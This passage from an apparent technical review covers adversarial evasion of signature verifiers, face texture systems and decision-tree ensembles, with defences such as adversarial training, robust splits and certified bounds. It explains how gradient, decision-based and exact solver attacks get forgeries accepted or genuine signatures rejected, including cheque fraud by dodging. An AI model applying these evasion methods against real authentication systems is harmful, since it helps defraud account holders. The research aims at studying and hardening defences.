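The handcrafted systems misclassify about a quarter of unmanipulated signatures. The RBF kernel helped them on two datasets and otherwise made little difference. A separate threshold for each user would lower most of these error rates, but the attacks used one threshold for all users.

For each user under attack, the researchers picked a genuine signature, a skilled forgery and a "random forgery" (another person's ordinary signature). They chose only samples that all four systems had classified correctly. Judging by the percentages, each result is based on a little over 170 signatures.

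### The distance to a flat boundary

If we count the threshold as part of b, the boundary of a linear support vector machine lies where g(x) = w · x + b = 0. Moving a distance t along the weight vector w, which is the gradient of the score, gives

g(x + t · w/‖w‖) = w · x + b + t · (w · w)/‖w‖ = g(x) + t‖w‖

A refused sample has a negative score, which reaches zero when t = −g(x)/‖w‖. For an accepted sample, the attacker moves the other way. The distance to the boundary is therefore

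|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose that w = (3, 4), b = −10 and a forgery has the features (1, 1). Its score is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6 away. Moving 0.6 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) leads to (1.36, 1.48), where the score is 4.08 + 5.92 − 10 = 0.

### Regularising a support vector machine

This distance also shows how training can harden a linear machine. A standard support vector machine minimises

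½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for the user's signatures and −1 for everyone else's. The second term penalises examples that are on the wrong side or whose score is too close to zero. An example with a score of exactly 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so keeping the weights small keeps the margin wide. Lowering C gives this first term more influence, which is called stronger regularisation.

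An attacker who can move the features by a length of at most ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖. In the example, ε = 0.5 raises the score by at most 2.5, which is not enough to get the forgery accepted. Regularisation keeps ‖w‖ small, which makes the machine slightly more robust. A designer could strengthen this effect by training on yᵢ g(xᵢ) − ε‖w‖ instead of yᵢ g(xᵢ). However, a machine with a wide margin may misclassify more unmodified signatures where genuine and forged ones lie close together.

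Hafemann and colleagues did not compare different strengths of regularisation. Regularisation would limit the effect of changes to the features, whereas their attacker changes pixels. Suppose a network's features change by at most L = 0.01 times the length of any pixel change. Moving the features by 0.6 then takes a pixel change of length at least 60, which over 33,000 pixels is a root-mean-square change of 60/√33,000 ≈ 0.33 brightness levels. Halving L would double this minimum without any change to the support vector machine. No such L exists for CLBP, because an arbitrarily small change to a pixel can switch its code.

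### Why an RBF score returns to a constant

An RBF machine has no such simple distance formula, and far from the data its score levels off instead of continuing to rise or fall. Take a machine with a single support vector, one of the user's own signatures, and let d be the distance from it:

g(x) = 2 exp(−d²) − 0.5

The score is 1.5 at d = 0, about 0.24 at d = 1, −0.46 at d = 2 and −0.4998 at d = 3, where it is almost equal to its constant term, b = −0.5. The machine accepts everything within about 1.18 of the support vector and rejects everything farther away.

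More support vectors give the accepted region a more complicated shape, but the machine still rejects every remote point as long as b is below the threshold. A random change that moves the features far will then make the machine reject a genuine signature, but will almost never make it accept a forgery.

### The attacks with full knowledge

Hafemann and colleagues first gave the attacker complete knowledge of the system. CLBP has no usable gradient, so they attacked it only with two gradient-free methods. The annealing attack repeatedly adds random noise and mostly keeps the changes that move the score in the desired direction. The decision-based attack, like the one by Dong and colleagues on face networks, starts from an image that already gets the wrong decision and moves it towards the original. They also used a single gradient step and the Carlini-Wagner attack on SigNet, because its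 features are differentiable.

| Features and classifier | Attack | Genuine signatures rejected | Random forgeries accepted | Skilled forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLBP, linear | Annealing | 63% | 37% | 39% |
| CLBP, linear | Decision-based | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| CLBP, RBF | Annealing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLBP, RBF | Decision-based | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SigNet, linear | Annealing | 99% | 0% | 2% |
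| SigNet, linear | Decision-based | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| SigNet, linear | Single gradient step | 99% | 1% | 29% |
| SigNet, linear | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| SigNet, RBF | Annealing | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| SigNet, RBF | Decision-based | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| SigNet, RBF | Single gradient step | 98% | 1% | 20% |
| SigNet, RBF | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Getting a genuine signature rejected is a form of dodging, and it can be profitable. For example, someone could pay with a signed cheque that looks valid to the recipient but that the bank's software rejects.

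### Noise on handcrafted features

The decision-based attack made the handcrafted RBF system reject every genuine signature with an average noise of 10⁻⁹ brightness levels out of 255. The flat background probably explains this. Most pixels in a cleaned signature image are exactly zero, as are their neighbours, so they all receive the same code. Noise of any size breaks these ties at random, which changes the codes of thousands of pixels at once and moves the counts far from those of any real signature.

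At that distance the RBF score returns to its constant term, and the system rejects the image regardless of who signed it. This would explain both the 100% and the 0%.

The linear machine's results fit the same explanation. If noise moves every image to roughly the same remote part of the feature space, the decision depends only on which side of a user's boundary that part lies. The rates for genuine and forged signatures should then add up to about 100%, and under the annealing attack they do (63% and 37%). On the PUC-PR data, the attack got exactly a third of each kind of forgery accepted and two thirds of the genuine signatures rejected. Starting with a skilled forgery or a stranger's signature made little difference. The linear machine therefore probably accepted these images because they lay in a remote part of the feature space on the user's side of the boundary, not because they resembled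 the user's writing. Linear machines also accepted a remote part of the feature space when Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar sent them random vectors.

The 0% is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the researchers attacked only forgeries that the system had already rejected. At the threshold they used, the handcrafted RBF systems accept between 20% and 27% of unmodified skilled forgeries, so a practised forger has a reasonable chance of success without computing any modification.

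The attacks were also weak. Against SigNet, the same two gradient-free methods got at most 3% of forgeries accepted, while the Carlini-Wagner attack got nearly all of them past the same classifiers. The Carlini-Wagner attack could not be run on CLBP, and both gradient-free methods stopped after 1,000 steps. The decision-based attack is further limited if it starts from random noise, one of the options Hafemann and colleagues describe. The RBF system rejects noise immediately, so noise is a starting point only for an attacker who wants a rejection.

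An ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so rounding would remove the tiny noise behind the 100% result. The smallest change such a file can store, one level in one of 33,000 pixels, has a root-mean-square of about 0.0055. An attacker would have to insert unrounded numbers after the software has cleaned the image. The annealing attack used more noise, averaging 0.36 levels on each of the four datasets. The identical averages suggest that its first random step was usually enough.

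### Steering the learned features

With SigNet, the choice of kernel made almost no difference against an attacker with full knowledge. The network's features change smoothly with the pixels, so the Carlini-Wagner attack can alter a forgery until its features are close to those of the user's own signatures, where an RBF machine also accepts it. A small accepted region therefore protects against random changes to a forgery but not against an attacker who can calculate which changes to make.

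The Carlini-Wagner attack needed more noise to get a forgery accepted than to get a genuine signature rejected. Rejection took a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 levels, while acceptance took 3.2 to 3.6 for a skilled forgery and 6.1 to 6.6 for a random one. The amount of noise needed depended more on the dataset than on the kernel. Against the linear support vector machine, a random forgery needed 3.4 levels on CEDAR and 7.8 on MCYT-75.

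Hafemann and colleagues contrast these values with 0.004 for object recognition and conclude that signatures need far more noise, but the scales may not match. The paper describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as working on pixels between 0 and 1, where 0.004 is about 1 brightness level out of 255. If the object recognition figure uses that scale, getting a signature rejected takes about as much noise as fooling an object classifier, and only the acceptance attacks clearly take more. Some of the manipulated forgeries had visible noise.

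### Attackers with less information

The researchers then withheld parts of the system from the attacker. In one test, the attacker knows the feature network but trains a substitute support vector machine, using other people's signatures and a few of the victim's that were not used to train the real system. In the other, the attacker also trains a substitute network of the same design on signatures from different people. The table shows the success of the Carlini-Wagner attack on systems with SigNet features.

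| Goal | Classifier | Full knowledge | Substitute classifier | Substitute network and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a genuine signature | Linear | 100% | 80% | 7% |
| Reject a genuine signature | RBF | 100% | 92% | 9% |
| Pass a random forgery | Linear | 97% | 47% | 0% |
| Pass a random forgery | RBF | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Pass a skilled forgery | Linear | 99% | 72% | 2% |
| Pass a skilled forgery | RBF | 100% | 83% | 2% |

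The RBF machine did worse than the linear one when the attack used a substitute classifier. For random forgeries the gap is 28 percentage points, too large to be explained by chance with this many signatures. Hafemann and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the attack made slightly larger changes when it targeted the RBF machine, which may have moved more forgeries far enough to cross the real classifier's boundary.

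A network trained on other people's signatures hardly helped the attacker get forgeries accepted. It did help get genuine signatures rejected when the attacker took a single gradient step, which succeeded 60% of the time against the linear machine and 64% against the RBF machine. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change that fools the attacker's own model, and such a change often fails to fool a different one.

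None of these attacks was designed to transfer, so the result is weak evidence that keeping the network secret is a good defence against forgers. *DR-SigAttack* describes an attack that is designed to transfer, using a substitute network tuned to pick up the details of pen strokes, and reports high success on three signature datasets even after various defences were applied.

### Hardening the network and cleaning the image

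Hafemann and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training, applying them only to the feature network and training the support vector machines as before. Ensemble training mixes clean signatures with ones altered by a single gradient step, computed on the network itself or on two others. Min-max training, also used for the face networks, trains on signatures altered by the most damaging change within a fixed limit. A higher limit made the network less accurate, so they chose a low one.

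They also tested background removal, which sets every pixel fainter than a threshold back to zero. The table gives the results for the linear SVM when the attacker knows everything except that the system will clean the image.

| Training of the network | Noise to reject a genuine signature | Noise to pass a random forgery | Noise to pass a skilled forgery | Genuine signatures still rejected after cleaning | Random forgeries still accepted after cleaning | Skilled forgeries still accepted after cleaning |
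|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 18% | 0% | 12% |
| Ensemble | 1.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| Min-max | 3.2 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 77% | 45% | 77% |

Averaged over the two kernels, min-max training raised the noise needed for a rejection from about 1.4 to 3.3 levels. But before cleaning, the Carlini-Wagner attack still made the systems reject every genuine signature and accept at least 97% of random forgeries and all skilled ones. The defence makes manipulation easier to see, which helps only if a person or a detector looks at the image. The researchers give no equal error rates for the hardened systems, so we can't tell how many more honest users they would reject.

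The single-step attack's success rate at getting skilled forgeries accepted even rose after min-max training, from 41% to 49% against the linear SVM and from 34% to 46% against the RBF SVM.

Cleaning the image worked well with an ordinary network but poorly with a hardened one, so the two defences partly cancel each other out. This is probably because the threshold erases small, faint changes but not the larger ones that a hardened network forces the attacker to make. With min-max training and an RBF machine, 84% of manipulated skilled forgeries still passed.

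Background removal also works best when the attacker doesn't expect it. Hafemann and colleagues warn that an attacker who does can restrict the changes to pixels dark enough to survive, although the threshold makes those changes harder to calculate. For the handcrafted systems, background removal eliminated nearly all of the attack's effect. Rejections by the RBF machine fell from 100% to less than 1%, as one would expect if the noise worked by breaking ties in the background.

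All of these attacks used digital images, like those a customer might submit in an app for cashing cheques. An attacker who prints the noise on paper can add ink but not remove it, and in early experiments this restriction raised the required noise by about half.

### Later attacks on signatures

More recent signature systems often drop the separate support vector machine and compare the embeddings of two signatures. In *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked one such network, also called SigNet but different from the SigNet discussed above. Standard gradient attacks made the network reject up to 100% of genuine signatures but almost never made it accept a forgery.

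Guo and colleagues then designed an attack for signatures. It starts from a skilled forgery and adjusts the image to bring its embedding close to that of a genuine signature, while matching the style of the strokes and limiting the overall change. On CEDAR, 99.71% of the forgeries were accepted, compared with 0% under most standard attacks. On a dataset of Bengali signatures, 82.93% were accepted. After adversarial training, the figures were still 93.7% and 51.8%.

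The standard attacks may have done badly partly because Guo and colleagues ran each with a few fixed settings, whereas the 2019 study's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack searched for the best balance for each image. Either way, the same verifier went from apparently secure to almost defenceless when the attack changed, which is another reason to distrust the 0% for the handcrafted RBF system. However, the new attack requires a clear picture of the victim's signature.

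Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, trained a network to produce the manipulation in one pass, without a new calculation for each image. The attack reduced the accuracy of three distance-based signature verifiers from 97–100% to 32–50%. These figures overstate the danger at a login, because the attack alters both images in each pair, including the reference that the system would normally store. They also combine false accepts and false rejects. If half of the test pairs are genuine, a verifier that rejects everything scores 50%, so the errors in the two results near 50% could all be rejected genuine signatures.

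Forgers can also generate whole signatures. *Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures* (2023) reports that the false accept rate for generated forgeries correlated with how closely their structure resembled that of real signatures, and that adding such forgeries to the training data improved the verifier. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attacks succeed considerably more often on poor-quality signatures, even when the system was trained on clean ones.

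### Texture features for face identification

The idea that handcrafted features resist attacks better than learned ones has returned in face recognition. Zhabska, Merkulova and Bychkov (2026), in *Determining the impact of adversarial cyberattacks*, studied a system that describes a face by the directions of its edges and by a relative of the local binary patterns in CLBP, then identifies the enrolled person with the closest description. They write that attacks reduce the accuracy of neural networks by 26% to 76% but reduce their system's accuracy by only 1.5%.

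The experiment can't support this comparison. For the "attack", the researchers used software to remove the lower part of the face, imitating a mask or patch. They did not compute a manipulation against the texture features or run a neural network on the same pictures. The percentages for neural networks come from other studies, which used optimized attacks.

Zhabska and colleagues ranked six datasets by difficulty and calculated how much accuracy fell, on average, from one dataset to the next. It fell by 10% with whole faces and 11.5% with covered ones. The 1.5% they report is the difference between these two figures, so it isn't a loss of accuracy either. If covering the face had lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points on every dataset, the difference would have been zero.

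The actual losses ranged from 5 percentage points on one dataset of posed photographs to 30 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the system identified 22 of 40 people from whole faces and 10 from covered ones. The researchers call the loss statistically insignificant on five of the six datasets, but each test used only 40 pictures. Across all six datasets, correct identifications fell from 159 to 125 out of 240, which is clearly significant by the formula they use (z ≈ 3.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96).

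Zhabska and colleagues acknowledge that they made no direct comparison with neural networks. They argue that manipulations optimized for a neural network should have less effect on texture features, which is plausible but applies only to attackers who do not know which system they face. The signature experiments tested an attacker who did know, and noise far too faint to see made a texture-based system reject every genuine user.

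## Evasion and hardening of tree ensembles

Like those texture codes, decision trees can be sensitive to tiny changes. A tree only checks whether a feature lies above or below a threshold, so a feature that starts close to the threshold needs only a tiny change to cross it. The attacks on forests described so far used guesses or random inputs, but an attacker who knows the trees can calculate the smallest change that reverses the decision.

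### A sample beside a threshold

Suppose a login system uses a decision tree with a single test, which accepts a sample if feature A is at least 0.50. An impostor whose sample has A = 0.49 can get in by raising A by 0.01. An attacker who can read the threshold can find this change even though the score is flat around 0.49.

Now suppose the login uses three trees and accepts a sample if two of them vote for it.

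| Tree | Votes to accept if | Impostor's value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ≥ 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B ≥ 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 3 | C ≥ 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The cheapest way to win two votes is to change A and B. There are four common ways to measure the size of such a change:

- the number of features changed (L₀), here 2
- the total change (L₁), here 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05
- the straight-line distance (L₂), here √(0.01² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.041
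- the largest change to any one feature (L∞), here 0.04

By the last measure, evading the vote is four times as hard as evading the first tree alone. But if tree 2 tested whether A is at least 0.51, raising A by 0.02 would win both votes. A forest therefore gains little protection from trees that apply nearly the same test.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and the forest's output stays the same as long as every feature stays within its interval. An attacker therefore only has to choose an interval for each feature and move the feature to that interval's nearest edge. The number of combinations is finite but can be enormous.

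Kantchelian and colleagues use a solver to search these combinations. Their mixed-integer program has a variable p for each question in the forest, which is 1 if the feature is below the threshold and 0 if not. It also has a variable l for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered sample ends up there.

The constraints make these variables describe a possible sample. If A is below 0.50, it must also be below 0.51, so p(A < 0.50) ≤ p(A < 0.51). Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and it must be the leaf to which the answers lead. To turn a refusal into an acceptance, the values vᵢ of the active leaves must add up to at least the decision threshold, here zero:

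Σᵢ vᵢ lᵢ ≥ 0

The solver looks for the solution that changes the original sample least. If it finishes, no smaller change can work. A gradient attack can't establish this, because it may find one change that works and miss a smaller one.

### Telling a 2 from a 6

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained the models on 11,876 images and tested them on another 1,990. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

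| Model | Test error | Images wrong | Calculation of the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, L₁ penalty on the weights | 1.5% | 30 | Exact |
| Linear, L₂ penalty on the weights | 1.5% | 30 | Exact |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.25% | 5 | Exact |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | 4 | Exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | 4 | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | 5 | Approximate |
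| RBF support vector machine | 0.25% | 5 | Approximate |

The last five models differ by at most one misclassified image, so ordinary accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. To compare their robustness, the researchers took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model.

The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade by all four measures. The RBF support vector machine seemed the hardest. The neural network and the two groups of linear classifiers were about equally hard to evade. Of the two linear models, the one with the L₁ penalty was easier to evade because the penalty concentrates weight on a few pixels.

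Kantchelian and colleagues published the distances only as box plots. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) repeated the task with boosted trees of the same number and depth. Over 100 images, fooling the trees took an average total change of 0.72, less than turning a single pixel from black to white. When the attacker could change every pixel, the largest change needed to any pixel averaged 0.064, or about 16 of 255 brightness levels.

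The researchers' searches for the neural network and the RBF machine were approximate and may have missed smaller changes, so these two models may be less robust than they appeared. The trees were also less robust than the three linear models, whose distances are exact, so the evidence that trees were fragile on this task is stronger than the evidence that the RBF machine was the most robust.

An approximate search can greatly overestimate how much an input must change to fool a model. Chen and colleagues also attacked their boosted trees with a method that uses only the predicted label. Its estimate of the largest change needed to any pixel averaged 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum of 0.064.

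The trees are fragile partly because more than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are completely black or white. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ordinary boosted trees often place their thresholds very close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.01 separates black pixels from white ones as well as a threshold of 0.5, so little in ordinary training discourages it. But an attacker then only has to make a black pixel very slightly lighter to move it across the threshold.

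### Adding evasions during boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden the boosted trees by training them on evasions, a method they call adversarial boosting. Before growing each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to push its score as far as possible towards the wrong answer. They trained the new tree on the originals and the altered copies, all with the correct labels. Across 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images.

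The hardened model misclassified four test images instead of five, though it needed deeper trees. It was harder to evade than any other model when the attacker tried to change as few pixels as possible, but significantly easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees by the other three measures.

The solver could not finish on the hardened model after a day, so the researchers reported the smallest evasions it found within an hour. The true minimum cannot be larger than these. The hardened model's losses on three measures are therefore real, but its lead over the RBF support vector machine in the number of pixels changed is uncertain.

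The losses may have occurred because the training copies contained a few large changes and no small changes spread over the whole image. A model that no longer depends on a few pixels has to combine many weak clues, and an attacker who alters every pixel slightly can cross many thresholds at once. Another reason, Chen and colleagues suggest, is that evasions added in a later round affect only the trees grown from then on, so the first, unhardened trees remain in the model.

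### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen and colleagues hardened every tree from the start by changing how training chooses its questions. Ordinary training picks the feature j and threshold η with the highest score S, which measures how well the question separates the classes. Their method picks the question with the best score in the worst case:

(j\*, η\*) = arg max over j, η of [ min over ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of S(j, η, {x′ᵢ}) ]

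Here each training sample xᵢ can move anywhere within a box that extends by ε in both directions along every feature.

Suppose there are five genuine and five impostor samples, with these values:

| Feature | Genuine samples | Impostor samples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, 0.52, 0.53, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.46, 0.47, 0.47, 0.48, 0.48 |
| B | 0.30, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.75 |

A common score is information gain, which measures how much the answer to a question reveals about the class. In this example, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. With ε = 0.05, the two possible questions compare as follows.

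| Question | Correct without attack | Gain without attack | Correct in the worst case | Gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A at least 0.50? | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Is B at least 0.50? | 8 of 10 | 0.28 | 8 of 10 | 0.28 |

Ordinary training chooses A and robust training chooses B. Every value of A lies within 0.05 of the threshold, so an attacker could move all ten samples to the wrong side. If the attacker moves only some of them, leaving for example two genuine and two impostor samples below the threshold and three of each above it, the side a sample falls on does not help predict its class, and the gain is zero. No value of B is close enough to its threshold for the attacker to move it across.

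Calculating the worst case exactly would take too long on large datasets. If 30 samples lie close enough to a threshold to cross it, there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) ways to distribute them, and training has to consider many thresholds. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no sample moves, or the movable samples all go left, all go right, or all swap sides.

This rough approximation worked well on the digits. The table shows the average smallest change that fooled the boosted trees.

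| Measure | Ordinary training | Robust splits |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0.721 | 1.843 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.182 | 0.781 |
| Largest change to one pixel | 0.064 | 0.315 |

Accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Unlike adversarial boosting, robust splits helped by all three of these measures. They also helped a random forest, where the largest change rose from 0.121 to 0.341.

The gains were smaller on other kinds of data. On an RNA dataset, the largest change to a feature rose from 0.034 to 0.054, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. The digits may be an unusually easy case for this defence, since a threshold can move to the middle of the brightness range, where few pixels fall. When a feature's values are spread evenly, moving a threshold away from some samples brings it closer to others.

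### Single trees and forests

Chen and colleagues also tested single trees, boosted trees and random forests on two small medical datasets. They measured the size of an attack by its largest change to any feature. The table gives the exact size of the smallest successful attack, averaged over the attacked samples.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
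|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Single tree | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Breast cancer | 4 boosted trees | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Breast cancer | Forest of 60 trees | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.244 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes | Single tree | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Diabetes | 20 boosted trees | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Diabetes | Forest of 60 trees | 76.0% | 75.3% | 0.072 | 0.154 |

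With ordinary training, the forest was slightly harder to evade than the other models on both datasets, but after robust training the single tree was the hardest. On the diabetes data, the tree also became the least accurate model, so it gained part of its robustness by giving up accuracy. Two datasets of this size can't establish a general ranking, but they show that adding trees does not reliably make a model robust.

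Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, reached a similar conclusion with random forests. Adding trees had little effect once there were enough. Deeper trees seemed easier to evade on the larger or more complex datasets. On digits, however, Chen and colleagues found that making ordinary trees shallower was no substitute for robust splits.

Differences between the trees in an ensemble may matter more than the number of trees. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) used Kantchelian and colleagues' method to attack the best single tree on each of six datasets, then tried the altered inputs on other trees. Trees that classified samples much as the attacked tree did were fooled more often. Using trees that differ therefore helps against an attacker who knows only one of them, but one who knows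 the whole forest can search for a change that fools enough trees at once.

Limiting how many trees each feature influences can also harden a forest. *Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples* (Marcuzzi, 2019) divides the features into separate groups and trains each tree on one group. With five trees, an attacker who can change two features can affect at most two of the five votes. On a spam dataset, this forest was 59 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary random forest when two features were changed.

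The method suits systems that measure each feature separately, but not a forest that uses face embeddings. Changing a picture can alter every number in its embedding, so every tree may receive altered features.

### Guarantees for boosted trees

Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees with a guarantee that no change up to a given size can reverse certain decisions. Let y be +1 for a genuine sample and −1 for an impostor, and let F be the sum of the trees' scores fₜ. The decision is correct when yF(x) is positive. Their guarantee uses the inequality

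min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of yF(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of yfₜ(x + δ)

The left side is the worst result a real attacker can cause. On the right, the attacker may use a different change against each tree, which a real attacker cannot do. If the right side is still positive, no change of size ε or less can reverse the decision.

In the first three-tree example, all three trees correctly refuse the impostor, so each contributes +1. With ε = 0.03, the attacker can reverse only tree 1, so the sum is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and the refusal is guaranteed. With ε = 0.05, the attacker can also reverse tree 2, so the sum falls to −1 and the refusal is no longer guaranteed.

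The bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose one tree accepts if A ≥ 0.50 and another if A < 0.48. An attacker who starts at A = 0.49 with ε = 0.03 can reverse either tree's decision but not both at once, yet the bound is calculated as if both were reversed. For boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, Andriushchenko and Hein avoid this problem by computing the exact worst case for each feature separately.

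For deeper trees, they choose each new tree to minimise the loss under the bound. The table shows their results for distinguishing 2s from 6s when every pixel may change by up to 0.3. The error under attack includes every test image that the model already misclassifies or that an allowed change can make it misclassify.

| Training of the boosted trees | Error without attack | Error under attack | Upper bound on the error under attack |
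|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
| On evasions found by random search | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.9% |
| Robust splits (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5% | 6.9% | not given |
| With the bound | 0.7% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Training with the bound raised accuracy under attack from 10.4% to 96.2%. The bound was nearly exact for the hardened trees but looser for the ordinary ones. The hardened trees' thresholds mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.7, where changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 can't move it across them.

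Gains were again smaller on the diabetes data. With changes of up to 0.05, the error under attack fell from 55.2% to 35.7%, while the ordinary error rose from 22.7% to 27.3%. If the classes overlap heavily, a model can have a robustness guarantee and still make too many errors to be useful.

Andriushchenko and Hein guaranteed that their hardened tree ensemble's error under attack was at most 12.46% on all ten digits. The best neural network they compared had a guaranteed upper bound of 8.05%, while two others had bounds of 19.32% and 26.92%. The ranking of model families before hardening is therefore a poor predictor of their ranking afterwards.

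Later methods restrict the ensemble to make exact robustness checks fast. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) prunes a forest until thresholds on the same feature in different trees are far apart, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees. If an attacker can change a feature by at most 0.05, such thresholds must be more than 0.10 apart. The attacker can then use each feature against only one tree, so an algorithm can analyse the trees separately and add up the results. The pruned forests lost some accuracy but were usually more robust.

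### Recent results

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets and checked every result with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced one of the eight, GROOT, which calculates the worst case for each split much faster than earlier methods. Each cell in the table gives the median accuracy without an attack, followed by the accuracy under attack.

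| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | Boosted stumps with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97% / 86% | 97% / 86% | 95% / 88% | 94% / 83% |
| Malware | 58% / 41% | 59% / 58% | 60% / 57% | 60% / 60% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 92% / 83% | 94% / 92% | 94% / 88% | 92% / 90% |
| Credit | 73% / 70% | 70% / 69% | 74% / 71% | 73% / 72% |
| Payment fraud | 77% / 10% | 77% / 76% | 76% / 73% | 78% / 78% |
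| Income | 85% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 85% |

The problem is clearest in the fraud data, where changes of no more than about 0.00015 per feature reduced the ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%, while three robust methods kept nearly all of theirs. On the credit and income data, the ordinary forest was already about as robust as the hardened ones. The allowed changes differ in size between datasets, so the rows cannot be compared with one another.

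The boosted stumps did very well but took about 47 minutes to train on the fraud data, compared with 2.5 seconds for the GROOT forest and 0.3 seconds for the ordinary forest. The long training time would matter in a biometric system that trains a separate model for each user.

Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust because it nearly always predicts the most common class. In a login system trained mostly on impostors, such a model would refuse almost everyone.

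Training on evasions can also use an attack that suits trees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on data that included examples altered by random search. Retraining lowered accuracy without an attack by only 0.001. It also lowered the model's score against an attack that estimates gradients from 0.977 to 0.928, making the model slightly easier to fool with that attack. The original model was highly vulnerable to random search, but a test using only the gradient-estimating attack would have made it look almost impossible to fool.

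### When only some features can change

Ordinary tree ensembles are not fragile in every setting. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested detectors of network attacks. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of the packets they sent, but not those that describe the victim's replies.

At the largest allowed change, roughly fivefold in a typical feature, the exact solver certified that a random forest would still detect at least 98.8% of attacks and XGBoost at least 99.3%. Detection rates fell to 18.7% for a convolutional neural network and 66.7% for a transformer, another type of neural network. This ranking of the models is the reverse of the one on digits.

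Zaro suggested that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker can't change, but did not check this. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) allowed changes to every feature. On traffic from internet-connected devices, its attack evaded XGBoost 64.7% of the time at the largest budget, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size. These results are consistent with Zaro's explanation but don't confirm it, because the studies used different data and scales.

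### What carries over to biometric features

The same mechanism applies to biometric data, because typing times, gait measurements and embeddings are continuous numbers, and any of them can lie just beside a threshold. Verification is also a two-class task, like telling a 2 from a 6.

The distances and the ranking from digit images do not carry over to biometrics. Digit pixels are mostly black or white and can vary independently, whereas many biometric features depend on one another. For example, delaying one key press changes the intervals before and after it. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver can include some of these dependencies as constraints, but someone has to specify them for each biometric.

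Robust splits are a natural defence where an attacker can make only limited changes to the features. GROOT can also limit the perturbations to one class. For impersonation, training would then perturb the impostors' samples but not the genuine user's, which may cause fewer false rejects than training against attacks in both directions.

Robust splits would probably add little to a forest that uses face embeddings, because an attack on the face network can move the attacker's embedding close to the victim's.

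A short search found no biometric study that computed evasions against a single decision tree or tested a forest trained with robust splits. The biometric studies that hardened forests did so by adding examples to the training data. After such training, most attackers could still get past the forest in Garcia and colleagues' face login. The forests that Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar tested, however, stopped accepting random vectors after training with added noise. Neither experiment measured the smallest change that would evade the hardened forest, so it remains unknown how well tree-based biometric models can resist a fully informed attacker.

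## Recorded walking patterns against five classifiers

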